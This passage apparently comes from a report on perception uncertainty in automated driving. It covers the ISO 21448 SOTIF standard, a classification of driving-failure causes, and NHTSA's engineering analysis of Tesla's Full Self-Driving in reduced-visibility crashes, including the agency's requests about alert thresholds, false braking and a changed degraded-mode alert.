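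The international standard ISO 21448 covers the "safety of the intended functionality" (SOTIF), which concerns hazards that arise even though no part is broken. A segmentation network that mistakes glare for sky is an example, since the camera and software both work as built. The standard calls for developers to find the conditions that trigger such hazards, reduce the risk from known hazards, and show that the risk from unknown ones is acceptably low.

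Grewal and colleagues use SOTIF to sort the causes of driving failures into two groups. External unknown conditions are rare or unsupported surroundings, such as weather missing from the training data. Internal uncertain conditions are weaknesses of the network itself, for example from inadequate training. They say that when a highly automated car's monitor classifies the situation as unsafe, the car should hand over control to a human or activate another fail-safe mechanism. A handover requires enough time and a person who is ready to take over.

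### NHTSA's investigation of Tesla

The time left for the driver is central to the US investigation mentioned in Section 5. The investigation concerns Full Self-Driving (FSD), Tesla's camera-based driver assistance, which requires constant supervision.

NHTSA opened a preliminary evaluation of Tesla's FSD in October 2024 and upgraded it to an engineering analysis on 18 March 2026. According to NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026), in the crashes the agency reviewed, the system did not detect common conditions that impaired its view, or gave no alert until immediately before the crash. Tesla concluded that a later update might have affected three of the nine incidents. Gaps in Tesla's data and labelling may have led to under-reporting. The engineering analysis covers an estimated 3.2 million vehicles, up from 2.4 million (NHTSA, 2026).

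In a letter of 2 July, NHTSA asked Tesla for much of what a test of an uncertainty score would report: the confidence threshold that triggers each alert, the counts of true and false positives and negatives, and the times from the first sight of an obscured road to its detection, to the alert and to the system's disengagement. It also asked for a list of conditions that the system cannot recognise.

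Two requests concern the trade-off between missed warnings and false alarms. One asks what Tesla changed to reduce false braking in poor visibility, and whether this affected the rate of missed detections. The other asks why a 2024 update turned the "FSD Degraded" alert from red to yellow and removed its chime. None of this shows how the cars compute their confidence value, so the investigation isn't evidence for or against softmax confidence or any other score.

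FOX 13 Seattle's *NHTSA heightens investigation into Tesla's driver-assistance system*, citing Reuters, describes an engineering analysis as a required step before a recall. NHTSA's *Memo Granting IR Response Extension Request for EA26002-01* (2026) shows that the analysis was still open on 6 August 2026, when the agency extended the deadline for eight of its 24 requests to 23 September. Those eight include the requests on alert thresholds and false braking.
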